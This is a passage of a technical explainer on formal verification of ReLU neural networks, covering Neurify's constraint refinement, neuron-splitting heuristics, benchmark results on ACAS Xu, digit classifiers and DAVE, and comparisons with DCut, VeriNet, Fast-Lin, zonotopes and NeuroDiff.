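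Splitting on the sign of 2x − 3y gives two easier problems.

- If 2x − 3y > 0, the ReLU passes its value through and the output is 3x + y. Under this condition it stays below 11/3, the value at x = 1 and y = 2/3.
- If 2x − 3y ≤ 0, the ReLU returns 0 and the output is x + 4y, which is at most 5.

Both limits are below 5.5, which proves the property.

The added conditions were not needed here, because 3x + y never exceeds 4 anywhere in the box. An example that does need them is x − max(0, 3x − 1), with x between 0 and 1 and a limit of ½. Neurify's upper bound before splitting is 2/3. The function becomes x in the inactive case and 1 − 2x in the active case. Both reach 1 on the whole interval, so splitting without the conditions would raise the bound to 1. With the conditions x ≤ 1/3 in the inactive case and x ≥ 1/3 in the active case, the maximum in each case is 1/3, which is also the true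 maximum.

A condition such as 2x − 3y > 0 cuts the box at a slant. The signs of a function's coefficients then no longer determine where it is largest, so Neurify needs a linear-programming solver.

### The refinement loop

Neurify repeats the following steps.

1. It propagates symbolic intervals with the sloped bounds and lists the unstable neurons.
2. It asks the solver whether any permitted input could violate the property according to the output's symbolic bounds.
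3. If no such input exists, the case is safe. Otherwise the solver returns a candidate, and Neurify runs the real network on it. If the real output violates the property, the candidate is a counterexample.
4. If it does not, Neurify splits on an unstable neuron and analyses both cases, each with its new condition.

For a classifier, let t be the correct label and o another label. The solver looks for an input at which

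Eq_low(t) − Eq_up(o) < 0,

where the functions bound the two labels' scores. If this is impossible for every other label o, the correct label always scores highest.

The only variables in these linear programs are the network's inputs, because the symbolic functions eliminate the hidden neurons. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 4,804 ReLUs, the program has 784 variables, while Reluplex would need two variables for each ReLU, or 9,608, plus the pixels. Each split adds one condition to the program. The resulting cases are independent, so Neurify solves them in parallel with separate copies of lp_solve, an open-source solver, and moves work to idle threads.

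The Neurify paper by Wang and colleagues does not fully specify how a split changes the bounds of later neurons. A NeurIPS reviewer thought that the solver's results could give tighter intervals, and asked whether Neurify just repeats the pass and cuts off the split neuron's interval at 0. If so, the slanted condition from the split affects only the final query. Suppose the condition is y − x ≥ 0 on the unit square, and another neuron has the pre-activation y − x + 0.2. The condition makes that neuron stable, but concretizing over the whole square gives [−0.8, 1.2], so Neurify would treat the neuron as unstable and relax it needlessly.

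### Choosing the neuron

Neurify splits first on the neurons with the largest output gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's pre-activation. It computes these gradients backwards through the network, much as ReluVal does for its inputs. The gradient measures how strongly a neuron influences the output, but not how large the neuron's error is. Suppose neuron A has a range of [−0.1, 0.1] and an output weight of 3, while neuron B has a range of [−4, 4] and an output weight of 1. The largest error from the sloped bounds is 0.05 at A and 2 at B, so A contributes at most 0.15 to the output's error and B at most 2. Ranking by gradient would still put A first. ReluVal's smear score multiplies the gradient by the width of the range, but the Neurify paper mentions no such factor.

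According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, Neurify's code follows a stricter order than the paper describes. It starts with the first layer and moves on only after splitting every unstable neuron there. Their tool, VeriNet, instead picks the neuron in any layer whose error most affects the output bounds.

Splitting an early neuron can also tighten the sloped bounds of many later ones. Henriksen and Lomuscio point out in *DEEPSPLIT* (2021) that gradient rankings ignore this indirect effect. They tested its importance on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Their full method solved 75 cases in 31.6 seconds with 8,643 branches on average. Without the indirect effect in the ranking, it solved the same number in 429.9 seconds with 174,040 branches.

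Researchers are still looking for better splitting rules. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses counterexamples to guide the choice of neuron. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses the splits to derive additional constraints for the search, and scores the neurons on each path by influence to strengthen those constraints.

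### Conditions when the two functions differ

The Neurify paper writes a neuron's pre-activation z as a single function, Eq, when it describes splitting. This is accurate if Neurify has already split every unstable neuron in the earlier layers, because the lower and upper functions, Eq_low and Eq_up, are then identical. Otherwise, we know only that Eq_low ≤ z ≤ Eq_up.

In the inactive case z is at most 0, so Eq_low is also at most 0, and the solver can safely use the condition Eq_low ≤ 0. In the active case z is at least 0, so the solver can use Eq_up ≥ 0. VeriNet uses these conditions. An input where Eq_low is negative and Eq_up is positive satisfies both conditions, so the two cases overlap. The overlap makes the analysis less precise, but it is still sound.

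Using the stricter conditions, Eq_up ≤ 0 for the inactive case and Eq_low ≥ 0 for the active one, would leave a gap. In the deeper example network from the previous sections, the neuron r had the functions

Eq_low = (3x − y)/2 and Eq_up = (3x − y + 1)/2.

At x = 0 and y = ¾, the true pre-activation is −¼, while Eq_low is −3/8 and Eq_up is 1/8. This input meets neither strict condition, so the solver would exclude it and could miss a violation there.

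After the split, both of the neuron's functions are 0 in the inactive case. In the active case, Eq_low and Eq_up pass through unchanged, so any gap already between them remains. A split therefore removes the error that the neuron adds, but not the error from earlier layers.

The loose conditions also slow the search. In the same test of 75 cases, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared them with a tighter encoding that lets the solver track the errors the functions share. With the loose conditions, the search took 5.85 times as long and needed 82,966 branches on average.

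### Exact answers and 2ⁿ cases

If Neurify splits all n unstable neurons, every ReLU in each resulting case is linear. The output's lower and upper functions are the same, so the solver's answer is exact. Wang and colleagues prove this by noting that a network without unstable neurons has no error in its output bounds. In exact arithmetic, directed constraint refinement therefore always finishes with a definite answer, even if the worst output lies exactly on the limit, where bisection may never stop. On the network for max(x, y), splitting on the sign of y − x makes the output y in one case and x in the other. Neither exceeds 1, so one split proves the exact limit of 1.

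There can be up to 2ⁿ cases, but n includes only the unstable neurons. Wang and colleagues state that these are a small proportion of the ReLUs in most networks. Many cases may also be empty because their conditions contradict each other, and the solver detects this. With d inputs, the conditions from n neurons in the first hidden layer can divide the box into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

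regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For five inputs and 50 neurons this is 2,369,936, far below 2⁵⁰, which is about 10¹⁵. For 784 inputs and 50 neurons it is the full 2⁵⁰.

Neurify often finishes long before it has split every neuron, because it stops as soon as the bounds are good enough. But when Wang and colleagues plotted the running time for 37 aircraft properties and 60 digit properties that Neurify proved, they found that it increased exponentially with the depth of the search tree.

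### Times on the ACAS Xu networks

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on the fifteen ACAS Xu properties from the ReluVal paper. The ReluVal times they list match that paper to the last digit, so they probably copied the times instead of rerunning ReluVal.

| Property | ReluVal, seconds | Neurify, seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 14,603.27 | 458.75 | 31.8 |
| φ2 | 117,243.26 | 16,491.83 | 7.1 |
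| φ3 | 19,018.90 | 600.64 | 31.7 |
| φ4 | 441.97 | 54.56 | 8.1 |
| φ5 | 216.88 | 21.38 | 10.2 |
| φ6 | 46.59 | 1.48 | 31.5 |
| φ7 | 9,240.29 | 563.55 | 16.4 |
| φ8 | 40.41 | 33.17 | 1.2 |
| φ9 | 15,639.52 | 921.06 | 17.0 |
| φ10 | 10.94 | 1.16 | 9.4 |
| φ11 | 27.89 | 0.62 | 45.0 |
| φ12 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| φ13 | 148.21 | 38.11 | 3.9 |
| φ14 | 288.98 | 22.87 | 12.6 |
| φ15 | 876.80 | 91.71 | 9.6 |

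The time for φ1, the distant-intruder property, fell from about four hours to under eight minutes. Only φ12 became slower, by 0.026 seconds. The paper claims that Neurify is 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, but the mean of the fifteen speedups is about 16. The total time fell about ninefold, from 177,844 to 19,301 seconds, and φ2 accounts for 85 percent of the remaining time.

The paper is also inconsistent about the speedup over Reluplex. The introduction gives 5,000 times as the average, but the results section gives it as the maximum. Five of the fifteen speedups exceed 5,000, the largest is 148,872, and the median is 1,086.

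These times reflect both the sloped bounds and the new splitting method. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two effects on ACAS Xu, but they do on digit classifiers, where bisection works much less well.

### Digit classifiers

The clearest test used a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, in which each early neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. Wang and colleagues let every pixel in 100 images change by up to ε and allowed an hour per image.

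| ε | Undecided, sloped bounds alone | Undecided, with refinement | Proved, with refinement | Violations found, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

The paper calls all the undecided cases timeouts. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked where the timeouts came from when there was no refinement to run. Those timeouts are probably cases that the bounds could not settle.

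At ε = 5, refinement reduced the undecided cases from 58 to 12, and at least 44 of the 46 newly settled cases were proofs. Wang and colleagues report that it settled 18.88 percent more cases on average, which is the mean gain over the eight values of ε. More than half of that gain comes from the three largest values. Refinement settled 85 more cases there, but only one of them was a proof and the other 84 were violations. (The paper's summary table swaps the totals for this network, listing 91 safe cases and 476 violations.)

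Henriksen and Lomuscio later found a bug in Neurify that could have produced wrong results for convolutional networks. They fixed it as well as they could and reran the tool on 50 images. At ε = 5, it proved 37 cases, found 2 violations and left 11 undecided. The undecided share was 22 percent, compared with 12 percent in the original test. They also found that Neurify began splitting in the fully connected layers and skipped the convolutional ones, which made it incomplete on this network. It reported a numerical underflow on every image it left undecided at ε = 5 or above. Therefore, the proof that splitting all unstable neurons gives an exact answer does not apply to the program as they tested it.

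Neurify settled all 500 cases for the smallest of the three fully connected classifiers, which has 48 ReLUs. The results were less regular for the largest, which has 1,024.

| ε | Proved | Violations found | Settled, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 | 87 | 4 | 91 |
| 5 | 79 | 8 | 87 |
| 10 | 33 | 6 | 39 |
| 15 | 27 | 23 | 50 |

Cases are hardest at intermediate values of ε, where the bounds are too loose for a proof and counterexamples are still rare. Neurify found 8 violations at ε = 5 and 6 at ε = 10, even though any counterexample for ε = 5 is also one for ε = 10. If Wang and colleagues used the same images throughout, Neurify missed at least two violations at ε = 10 that it had found at ε = 5.

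Wang and colleagues nevertheless present Neurify as a good way to find counterexamples. The Carlini-Wagner attack, run with 20 random seeds, found only 47 percent of 60 violations from the fully connected networks. As in the ReluVal tests, this comparison favours the verifier, because Neurify had already solved all 60 cases. A better search can start from the solver's candidates. VeriNet, which follows gradients from them, found every violation in its tests on these networks in under a second, while Neurify timed out on several.

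### Malware detectors and a self-driving network

The Drebin networks classify Android apps as benign or malicious from 545,334 features. Wang and colleagues tested whether adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, could make the network call it benign. In the results table, the "safe" and "violated" rows are almost certainly swapped. As printed, the number of safe apps for the smallest network, which has 100 ReLUs, rises from 0 to 12 out of 100 as the allowed changes grow. This is impossible if the apps stay the same, since a larger set of changes includes the smaller one. The paper's summary table also confirms the swap. With the rows corrected, Neurify proved 100 apps safe for this network at the smallest setting and 77 at the largest. For a network with 400 ReLUs, it proved only 11 safe at the largest setting and left 74 undecided.

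The largest network tested was DAVE, a convolutional network that reads a colour image from a car's camera and outputs a steering angle. It has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. The property required the angle to change by less than 30 degrees. Wang and colleagues tested ten images, with a one-hour limit for each case, and describe Neurify as the first formal tool to check such properties systematically on a network of this size.

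| Permitted change | Size | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input by up to ε | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| | 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of all changes up to ε | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | 300 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| | 700 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Brightness by up to ε | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast by a factor between ε and 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
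| | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Some of the four kinds of change are much harder to verify than others. If each input can change by 1, the changes can add up to 30,000. When the sum was limited instead, the largest limit at which Neurify proved the property for all ten images was 200. Brightness and contrast changes each have only one degree of freedom. The paper defines the brightness set with the same formula as the box for independent changes, but at ε = 10 it reports ten proofs for brightness and ten violations for the box. A brightness change must therefore mean shifting every input by the same amount.

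Neurify checks brightness and contrast by halving all the inputs' ranges together. This is sound because the permitted images lie along a line, so N small boxes along that line cover them all. Covering independent changes to every input would take N³⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes of that size. The results show that a symbolic pass can handle more than 10,000 ReLUs. But when every input could change independently, Neurify proved only half of the cases at the smallest size of change and one in ten at the next.

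### Cutting the box along a neuron's bound

Neurify's splits make a chosen neuron linear, while bisecting an input keeps the input region a box, over which a symbolic pass can compute concrete bounds quickly. Hjort and Rezine combine these advantages in DCut, a tool built on ReluVal with Neurify's sloped bounds. DCut cuts the input box along a flat boundary (a hyperplane) where one of a neuron's symbolic functions equals 0, then encloses each piece in a new box with tilted sides.

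They use the network for max(x, y) to show why this can help. Suppose bisection has halved x's range n times towards 1, leaving x between 1 − 1/2ⁿ and 1, while y lies between a and 1, with a below 1. The pre-activation y − x then ranges from a − 1 to 1/2ⁿ, so the neuron is unstable. Its upper line has the slope

λ = 1/((1 − a)2ⁿ + 1).

Adding x to the upper line gives x + λ(y − x + 1 − a), whose maximum, at x = y = 1, is

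1 + (1 − a)/((1 − a)2ⁿ + 1).

This exceeds 1 for every n. Hjort and Rezine print a slightly larger bound, because they drop −a from a numerator. With n = 1 and a = ½, theirs is 3/2 and the correct one is 5/4. Their conclusion still holds, and it holds for halving both inputs as well. After m halvings of y's range towards 1, a is 1 − 1/2ᵐ, and the bound becomes

1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 2ᵐ).

This is also always above 1. The example works only if the limit is exactly 1, because bisection would eventually prove any higher limit. ReluVal's monotonicity check would also prove the limit of exactly 1.

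DCut makes one cut along y − x = 0 and introduces the coordinates

x′ = (y − x)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2.

A solver finds the range of each coordinate in each piece. For the active case, where y is at least x, x′ lies in [0, √2/2] and y′ in [0, √2]. DCut treats the change of coordinates as an extra linear layer before the network, so the symbolic pass needs no other change. The output is (x′ + y′)/√2, which ranges over [0, 3/2]. This range is still too wide because the tilted box has twice the area of the triangle it encloses and includes points outside the original square. DCut then records that the neuron is active and repeats the pass in the original coordinates, where the output becomes y, which is at most 1. In the inactive case, the output becomes x in the same way.

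On this network, fixing the neuron's sign would have been enough, as in Neurify. The tilted box helps when the cut also affects other neurons. For the earlier pre-activation y − x + 0.2, the new coordinates give √2x′ + 0.2. Its minimum in the active case is 0.2, so a symbolic pass finds that this neuron is stable too. Hjort and Rezine say that Neurify encodes the whole network in a linear program, but in the Neurify paper the program contains only input variables. Their more relevant point is that DCut lets the cut tighten the bounds inside the network.

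For a neuron with different lower and upper functions, DCut makes up to three pieces. The neuron is certainly active in the piece where Eq_low ≥ 0 and certainly inactive in the piece where Eq_up ≤ 0. The third piece, where Eq_low ≤ 0 ≤ Eq_up, covers the remaining inputs, and the split would be unsound without it. For the neuron r above, the active piece covers five sixths of the unit square, the inactive piece is the single point x = 0, y = 1, and r stays undecided in the rest. Because a neuron can remain unstable after a cut, Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that DCut terminates.

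Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu properties, counting each pair of a property and a network as one instance. DCut analysed fewer subproblems in 93.53 percent of the instances. In one instance of φ1, DCut verified 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal verified 621,592. In one instance of φ3, DCut verified 64 and ReluVal verified 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 percent of the instances. They attribute this to the linear programs DCut solves to find the boxes for its pieces. 90.62 percent of the runs took under 10 seconds.

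The savings in subproblems may not come entirely from the cuts. DCut also uses Neurify's sloped bounds, so if Hjort and Rezine ran ReluVal with its original constant bounds, part of the difference comes from the better bounds. Testing a version of ReluVal with sloped bounds and ordinary bisection would have separated the two effects. DCut's verified subproblems had a lower average depth in only 45.82 percent of the instances, and in 22.72 percent for φ1. Hjort and Rezine suggest this may be because DCut settles the easy regions early and cuts the difficult ones many times. They also suspect that their rule for choosing the neuron may be poor. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which favours bisection, and they did not test DCut on images.

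## Dependencies between neurons that symbolic intervals lose

Splitting on a neuron removes its relaxation error but doubles the number of cases. It would take less computation if errors could cancel on their own, as inputs do in a symbolic interval, but they cannot in Neurify's published method. Wang and colleagues describe symbolic linear relaxation as "keeping track of relaxed dependencies across inputs", and the inputs are the only variables in its two functions. If two neurons depend on the same unstable neuron, Neurify does not record that they share its error.

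### An error that fails to cancel

Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let n = max(0, x). Two neurons in the next layer, with outputs b and c, both compute max(0, n + 1), and the network outputs b − c. Since b and c are always equal, the true output is always 0.

Neurify's slope at n is ½, so n lies between ½x and ½x + ½. Adding 1 gives the functions ½x + 1 and ½x + 3/2, which are positive on the whole range. The two later neurons are therefore stable, and b and c both keep these functions. For the output, Neurify subtracts c's lower function from b's upper one:

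Eq_up = (½x + 3/2) − (½x + 1) = ½.

By the same calculation, Eq_low is −½, so the output interval is [−½, ½]. The x terms cancel, but the gap of ½ between n's two lines remains. The output could reach ½ only if n were on its upper line when computing b and on its lower line when computing c, which is impossible for the same input. This is the dependency problem, caused here by a hidden neuron instead of an input.

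More generally, suppose the lines around n are a distance m apart, and n reaches the output along two paths through stable neurons, with overall weights α and β. The output contains the term (α + β)n, so the gap at n should widen the output interval by |α + β|·m. Neurify widens it by (|α| + |β|)·m, which is the same amount if the weights have the same sign. In the example the weights are 1 and −1, so the widening should be 0 but is 1. An early neuron in a deep network reaches the output along many paths, usually with weights of both signs.

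Plain intervals, which can repair some of Neurify's loose lower bounds, are no help here. They give [−1, 1], as does ReluVal.

### One function and a row of errors

Error-based symbolic interval propagation, which Henriksen and Lomuscio describe formally, keeps the shared errors. Each neuron has a single function q(x) instead of two, along with a row of numbers. The function q(x) is the value the neuron would have if every earlier unstable neuron lay on its lower line. Each number in the row is the most that q(x) would change if one particular earlier neuron moved to its upper line. The rows of a layer form an error matrix E, with one column for each neuron relaxed so far.

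One layer takes three steps.

1. The affine step multiplies both parts by the weights: the new q is Wq + b, and the new E is WE. There is no need to treat positive and negative weights separately.
2. To get a neuron's lower function, add the negative entries of its row to q. To get its upper function, add the positive ones. Concretizing these two functions gives the numerical bounds l and u.
3. A stable active neuron keeps its q and its row, and an inactive one sets both to 0. For an unstable neuron, multiply both by the slope λ and append a new column to the matrix. Its only nonzero entry is −λl, the distance between the two lines, in this neuron's row.

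The method is sound because an unstable neuron's output always lies somewhere between λz and λz − λl. It therefore equals λz + t·(−λl) for some t between 0 and 1. The value of t depends on the input in a complicated way, but for any one input, all later neurons see the same t. Substituting this through the layers gives an exact expression for the pre-activation of neuron k,

z = q(x) + Σ E(k, h)·t(h),

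where the sum runs over the relaxed neurons h. Setting each t(h) to 0 or 1, according to the sign of its coefficient, gives the two bounding functions. By that point, contributions from the same neuron along different paths have already combined into one coefficient.

In the example, n is the only relaxed neuron, so there is one error column.

| Quantity | q(x) | Error from n |
|---|---|---|
| n | ½x | ½ |
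| b | ½x + 1 | ½ |
| c | ½x + 1 | ½ |
| b − c | 0 | 0 |

The output interval is exactly 0.

If b and c were the scores of two labels, a verifier would have to subtract one score's errors from the other's before adding up the positive ones. Bounding each score first would bring back the gap of ½. Henriksen and Lomuscio state this rule as a lemma, but its printed condition has the wrong sign because it adds the negative entries of the difference between the two error rows. Proving that a label t always scores below the correct label requires an upper bound on t's score minus the correct label's score, so the condition should add the positive entries.

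The signs matter to anyone implementing the condition. Suppose t's score is n and c's score is always 0.6. The difference of the two q functions is ½x − 0.6, which is at most −0.1, and the only error, ½, is positive. Under the printed condition, the network would count as safe, even though t's score at x = 1 is 1, which is higher than c's score. The formula just before the lemma has the right signs.

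### An example where two functions do better

Now feed the same n to a single neuron, max(0, n − ¼). Its true range is [0, ¾].

Neurify's functions before the second ReLU are ½x − ¼, with range [−¾, ¼], and ½x + ¼, with range [−¼, ¾]. It relaxes each over its own range, so the slopes are ¼ and ¾. The functions after the ReLU are

Eq_low = x/8 − 1/16 and Eq_up = (3/8)(x + 1),

and the output interval is [−3/16, ¾].

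The error-based pass has q = ½x − ¼ and an error of ½. Because it keeps a single q, it can use only one slope, which must come from the neuron's whole range, [−¾, ¾], and is therefore ½. After the ReLU, q is ¼x − ⅛, the error from n is ¼, and the neuron adds a new error of 3/8. The lower bound is the minimum of q, −3/8, and the upper bound is the maximum of ¼x − ⅛ + ¼ + 3/8, which is ¾.

The error-based pass gives [−3/8, 3/4], and its lower bound is twice as far from the true minimum as Neurify's. The pass was exact on the first network because the errors cancelled. No errors cancel here, and Neurify benefits from relaxing its two functions separately, so neither method is always tighter than the other.

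The error-based pass also misses some dependencies. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, n − ¼), and the network subtracts one from the other. The error from n cancels, but each of the two neurons adds its own column with an entry of 3/8. The pass treats these entries as independent, so it gives [−3/8, 3/8], although the true difference is always 0. Neurify's two functions give [−11/16, 11/16].

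### Fast-Lin and zonotopes

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares many verifiers within one framework. It states that Neurify and Fast-Lin, which use the same two lines at an unstable ReLU, also compute the same bounds. The two small networks are enough to test this claim.

Fast-Lin works backwards from the quantity it has to bound, which it first writes in terms of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, according to the sign of the neuron's total coefficient, and continues towards the inputs. For b − c, the two later neurons are stable, so the first substitution gives (n + 1) − (n + 1). The coefficient of n is therefore 0, and Fast-Lin computes exactly 0.

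For max(0, n − ¼), Fast-Lin first bounds n − ¼ by [−¾, ¾]. The slope is again ½, so the output lies between ½(n − ¼) and ½(n + ½). Replacing n with its own linear bounds gives ¼x − ⅛ and ¼x + ½, which concretize to [−3/8, ¾].

Both results match the error-based pass, not the two-function method in the Neurify paper. The statement is therefore wrong about the published method, but it is right about Neurify's later code if, as Henriksen and Lomuscio report, that code is error-based. Salman and colleagues support their claim by comparing the papers' drawings of the relaxation, but these show only a single neuron, and the difference arises when a later neuron combines several relaxed ones. It is unclear which version of Neurify produced the timings in the 2018 paper.

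Fast-Lin and the error-based pass agree because both in effect write an unstable neuron's output as λz plus an unknown error between 0 and −λl. Fast-Lin works backwards and adds up all the paths from that neuron before choosing a line, and this total equals the corresponding entry in the error matrix. Because the lines are parallel, the choice changes only the constant, so the input coefficients agree too.

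Zonotopes are a third way to do the same calculation. A zonotope is the set of points described by a list of affine forms, which, as in affine arithmetic, have one noise symbol for each source of uncertainty. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, gives numerically the same bounds as Fast-Lin. DeepZ's noise symbols range from −1 to 1, while t ranges from 0 to 1, but this difference only moves half of each error into the constant. Error-based propagation is therefore affine arithmetic with Neurify's lines at the ReLUs.

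The error-based form also has affine arithmetic's overhead, since every relaxed neuron adds a column. With d inputs and k relaxed neurons so far, a neuron needs d + 1 + k numbers, while a symbolic interval needs 2(d + 1), so the error-based form is smaller when k is below d + 1. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so the error terms soon outnumber the others. If all 300 ReLUs were unstable, the affine steps would take about 2 million multiplications, compared with 153,000 for symbolic intervals. On image networks, keeping the shared errors can take fewer multiplications than keeping two functions. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,024 ReLUs, the affine steps would take at most about 350 million, compared with 420 million for symbolic intervals.

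### VeriNet

Henriksen and Lomuscio built VeriNet on error-based propagation and designed it for image classifiers. It follows Neurify's refinement loop but adds a search for counterexamples. When the solver's candidate is not a real counterexample, VeriNet runs gradient descent from it to reduce the difference between the correct label's score and a wrong label's, moving any point that leaves the input box back inside. It splits on a neuron only if this search fails.

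The error matrix indicates which neuron to choose. Let T be the set of wrong labels whose score range still overlaps the correct label's. The score of neuron h is

|T|·|min(E(c, h), 0)| + Σ max(E(t, h), 0),

where c is the correct label and the sum runs over the labels t in T. The first term measures how far h's error lowers the correct label's bound. It carries the weight |T| because raising that bound helps against all remaining labels at once.

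In the earlier example of neurons A and B, this score picks B, whose error affects the output more. However, the score adds up the effects on the labels separately. If a neuron raises the outputs for c and t by the same amount, its error cancels in their difference, but the neuron still gets a high score through t. VeriNet may then split a neuron that doesn't affect the bound in question.

A split changes only the layers after the chosen neuron, so VeriNet recomputes only those. It also drops any wrong label that the solver has already ruled out in the parent case.

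Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify on 1,350 cases from the three fully connected digit classifiers in the Neurify paper. The tools established that 810 cases were safe and 453 were unsafe, both timed out on 81, and Neurify did not terminate on the remaining six. VeriNet was around ten times faster on most of the safe cases that required splitting. In the 2019 thesis behind the paper, Henriksen reports that VeriNet was usually 5 to 30 times faster on nontrivial safe cases.

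On the unsafe cases, VeriNet was 4,068 times faster than Neurify in total, counting each Neurify timeout as an hour. Almost all of this speedup came from the gradient search, since VeriNet had to split in only one unsafe case. If the Neurify code in this comparison was itself error-based, the results measure the effects of the search and the splitting rule and give little evidence about the value of tracking errors.

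On the convolutional digit classifier, the difference was smaller. With pixel changes of up to 5, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images safe, five more than Neurify. With changes of up to 15, neither tool proved any image safe, but VeriNet found 19 violations and Neurify found 12.

The largest test used a network that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The network had seven convolutional layers, 56,384 ReLUs and an accuracy of 85.56 percent. Henriksen and Lomuscio allowed an hour for each of 50 images, and believed the network was the largest that any complete method had verified by then.

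| Largest change per pixel | Proved | Violations found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

The pixel scale must run from 0 to 255, so each of these changes is at most one brightness level. Image files store only whole levels, so the changes for which VeriNet proved any robustness are too small to occur in a real file. VeriNet could handle a network of this size, but it could not prove robustness to changes a viewer might notice.

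VeriNet also handles sigmoid and tanh networks, whose best upper and lower lines usually have different slopes. It uses the lower line for q and records the largest gap between the two lines as the error. This effectively replaces the upper line with one that is parallel to the lower line and high enough to remain an upper bound. The same rule would work for a ReLU whose lower line is 0, but the largest gap is then u, and the neuron's output becomes an unknown between 0 and u. This loses all dependence on the inputs, though later neurons still share the same unknown.

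### Fresh variables

In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), Yang, Liu and colleagues give every unstable neuron a new variable that stands for its output. They treat this variable as an extra input to later neurons, with the range [0, u].

Their example has two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 4.5 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and is stable. The other has the pre-activation x − y, with range [−1, 1.5], so its output becomes a variable s between 0 and 1.5. The network's output is then 2x + 3y − s, with range [20, 27].

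Plain intervals also give [20, 27], because s occurs only once and cannot cancel with another term. The true range is [21.5, 26], and Neurify's lines give [21.2, 26.4]. A fresh variable helps only if it reaches a later neuron along more than one path, as n does in the network for b − c.

| Output | True range | Plain intervals | Neurify, two functions | Error-based and Fast-Lin | Fresh variables, constant bounds |
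|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b − c | 0 | [−1, 1] | [−½, ½] | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, n − ¼) | [0, ¾] | [0, ¾] | [−3/16, ¾] | [−3/8, ¾] | [0, ¾] |
| max(x, y) on the unit square | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 3/2] | [0, 3/2] | [0, 2] |

In the last row, replacing a neuron with a variable of range [0, 1] loses its dependence on the input x, just as ReluVal's constant did. Yang and colleagues prove that their method is more precise than an older kind of zonotope analysis, which discards all relations between unstable neurons. This row does not contradict their theorem, because DeepZ keeps those relations and gets [0, 3/2].

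Fresh variables with constant bounds work best when few neurons are unstable. Yang and colleagues counted the stable neurons in a digit classifier with 1,200 ReLUs, for one image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Only pixels within δ of white could change, and they could only become brighter. The last column gives the count for Planet, a much slower solver by Ehlers.

| δ | Plain intervals | Older zonotopes | Fresh variables | Planet |
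|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 472 | 782 | 1,176 | 1,189 |
| 0.4 | 247 | 339 | 790 | 1,089 |
| 0.6 | 181 | 195 | 250 | 772 |

Using fresh variables identifies nearly as many stable neurons as Planet does at δ = 0.1, but only a third as many at δ = 0.6, because the constant bounds have by then removed most of the dependence on the inputs.

Yang and colleagues also passed their bounds to Reluplex for 25 robustness queries on one ACAS Xu network. The total time fell from 32,992 to 5,076 seconds, and computing the bounds took less than a second per query. On one query, however, the answer changed from "violated" to "safe". Correct bounds cannot change a correct answer, so at least one run was wrong.

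### The difference between two networks

Shared errors matter most in comparisons of two nearly identical networks. Paulsen and Wang (2020) address this problem, which they call differential verification, in *NeuroDiff*. The task is to prove that the outputs of a network f and a compressed copy f′ with rounded weights never differ by more than a small amount on an input box.

The example network f has two inputs between −2 and 2 and two hidden layers of two neurons, and f′ is f with each weight rounded to the nearest whole number. If Neurify bounds the two networks separately, the lower and upper bounding functions for each network's output are about 14.5 apart. Subtracting one network's bounds from the other's adds these gaps together, so the difference between the outputs appears to range over [−21.83, 21.12].

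An earlier tool, ReluDiff, instead bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons in the two networks, f and f′, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron's weights are 1.9 and −1.9 in f, and 2 and −2 in f′. The two pre-activations differ by 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which is between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff uses these constants as bounds after the ReLU. NeuroDiff uses the sloped bounds 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ ± 0.2. These are half as far apart and keep some dependence on the inputs. NeuroDiff can then introduce a new variable for the difference after the ReLU, so that later occurrences of it cancel.

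| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Neurify on each network separately | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, with one fresh variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

NeuroDiff bounds a fresh variable with linear functions of the inputs, whereas Yang and colleagues use constants. Before concretizing an expression that contains the variable, NeuroDiff replaces the variable with one of these functions, chosen by the sign of its coefficient, as in the affine step. The variable has only one coefficient by then, so it is never set to both of its bounds at once.

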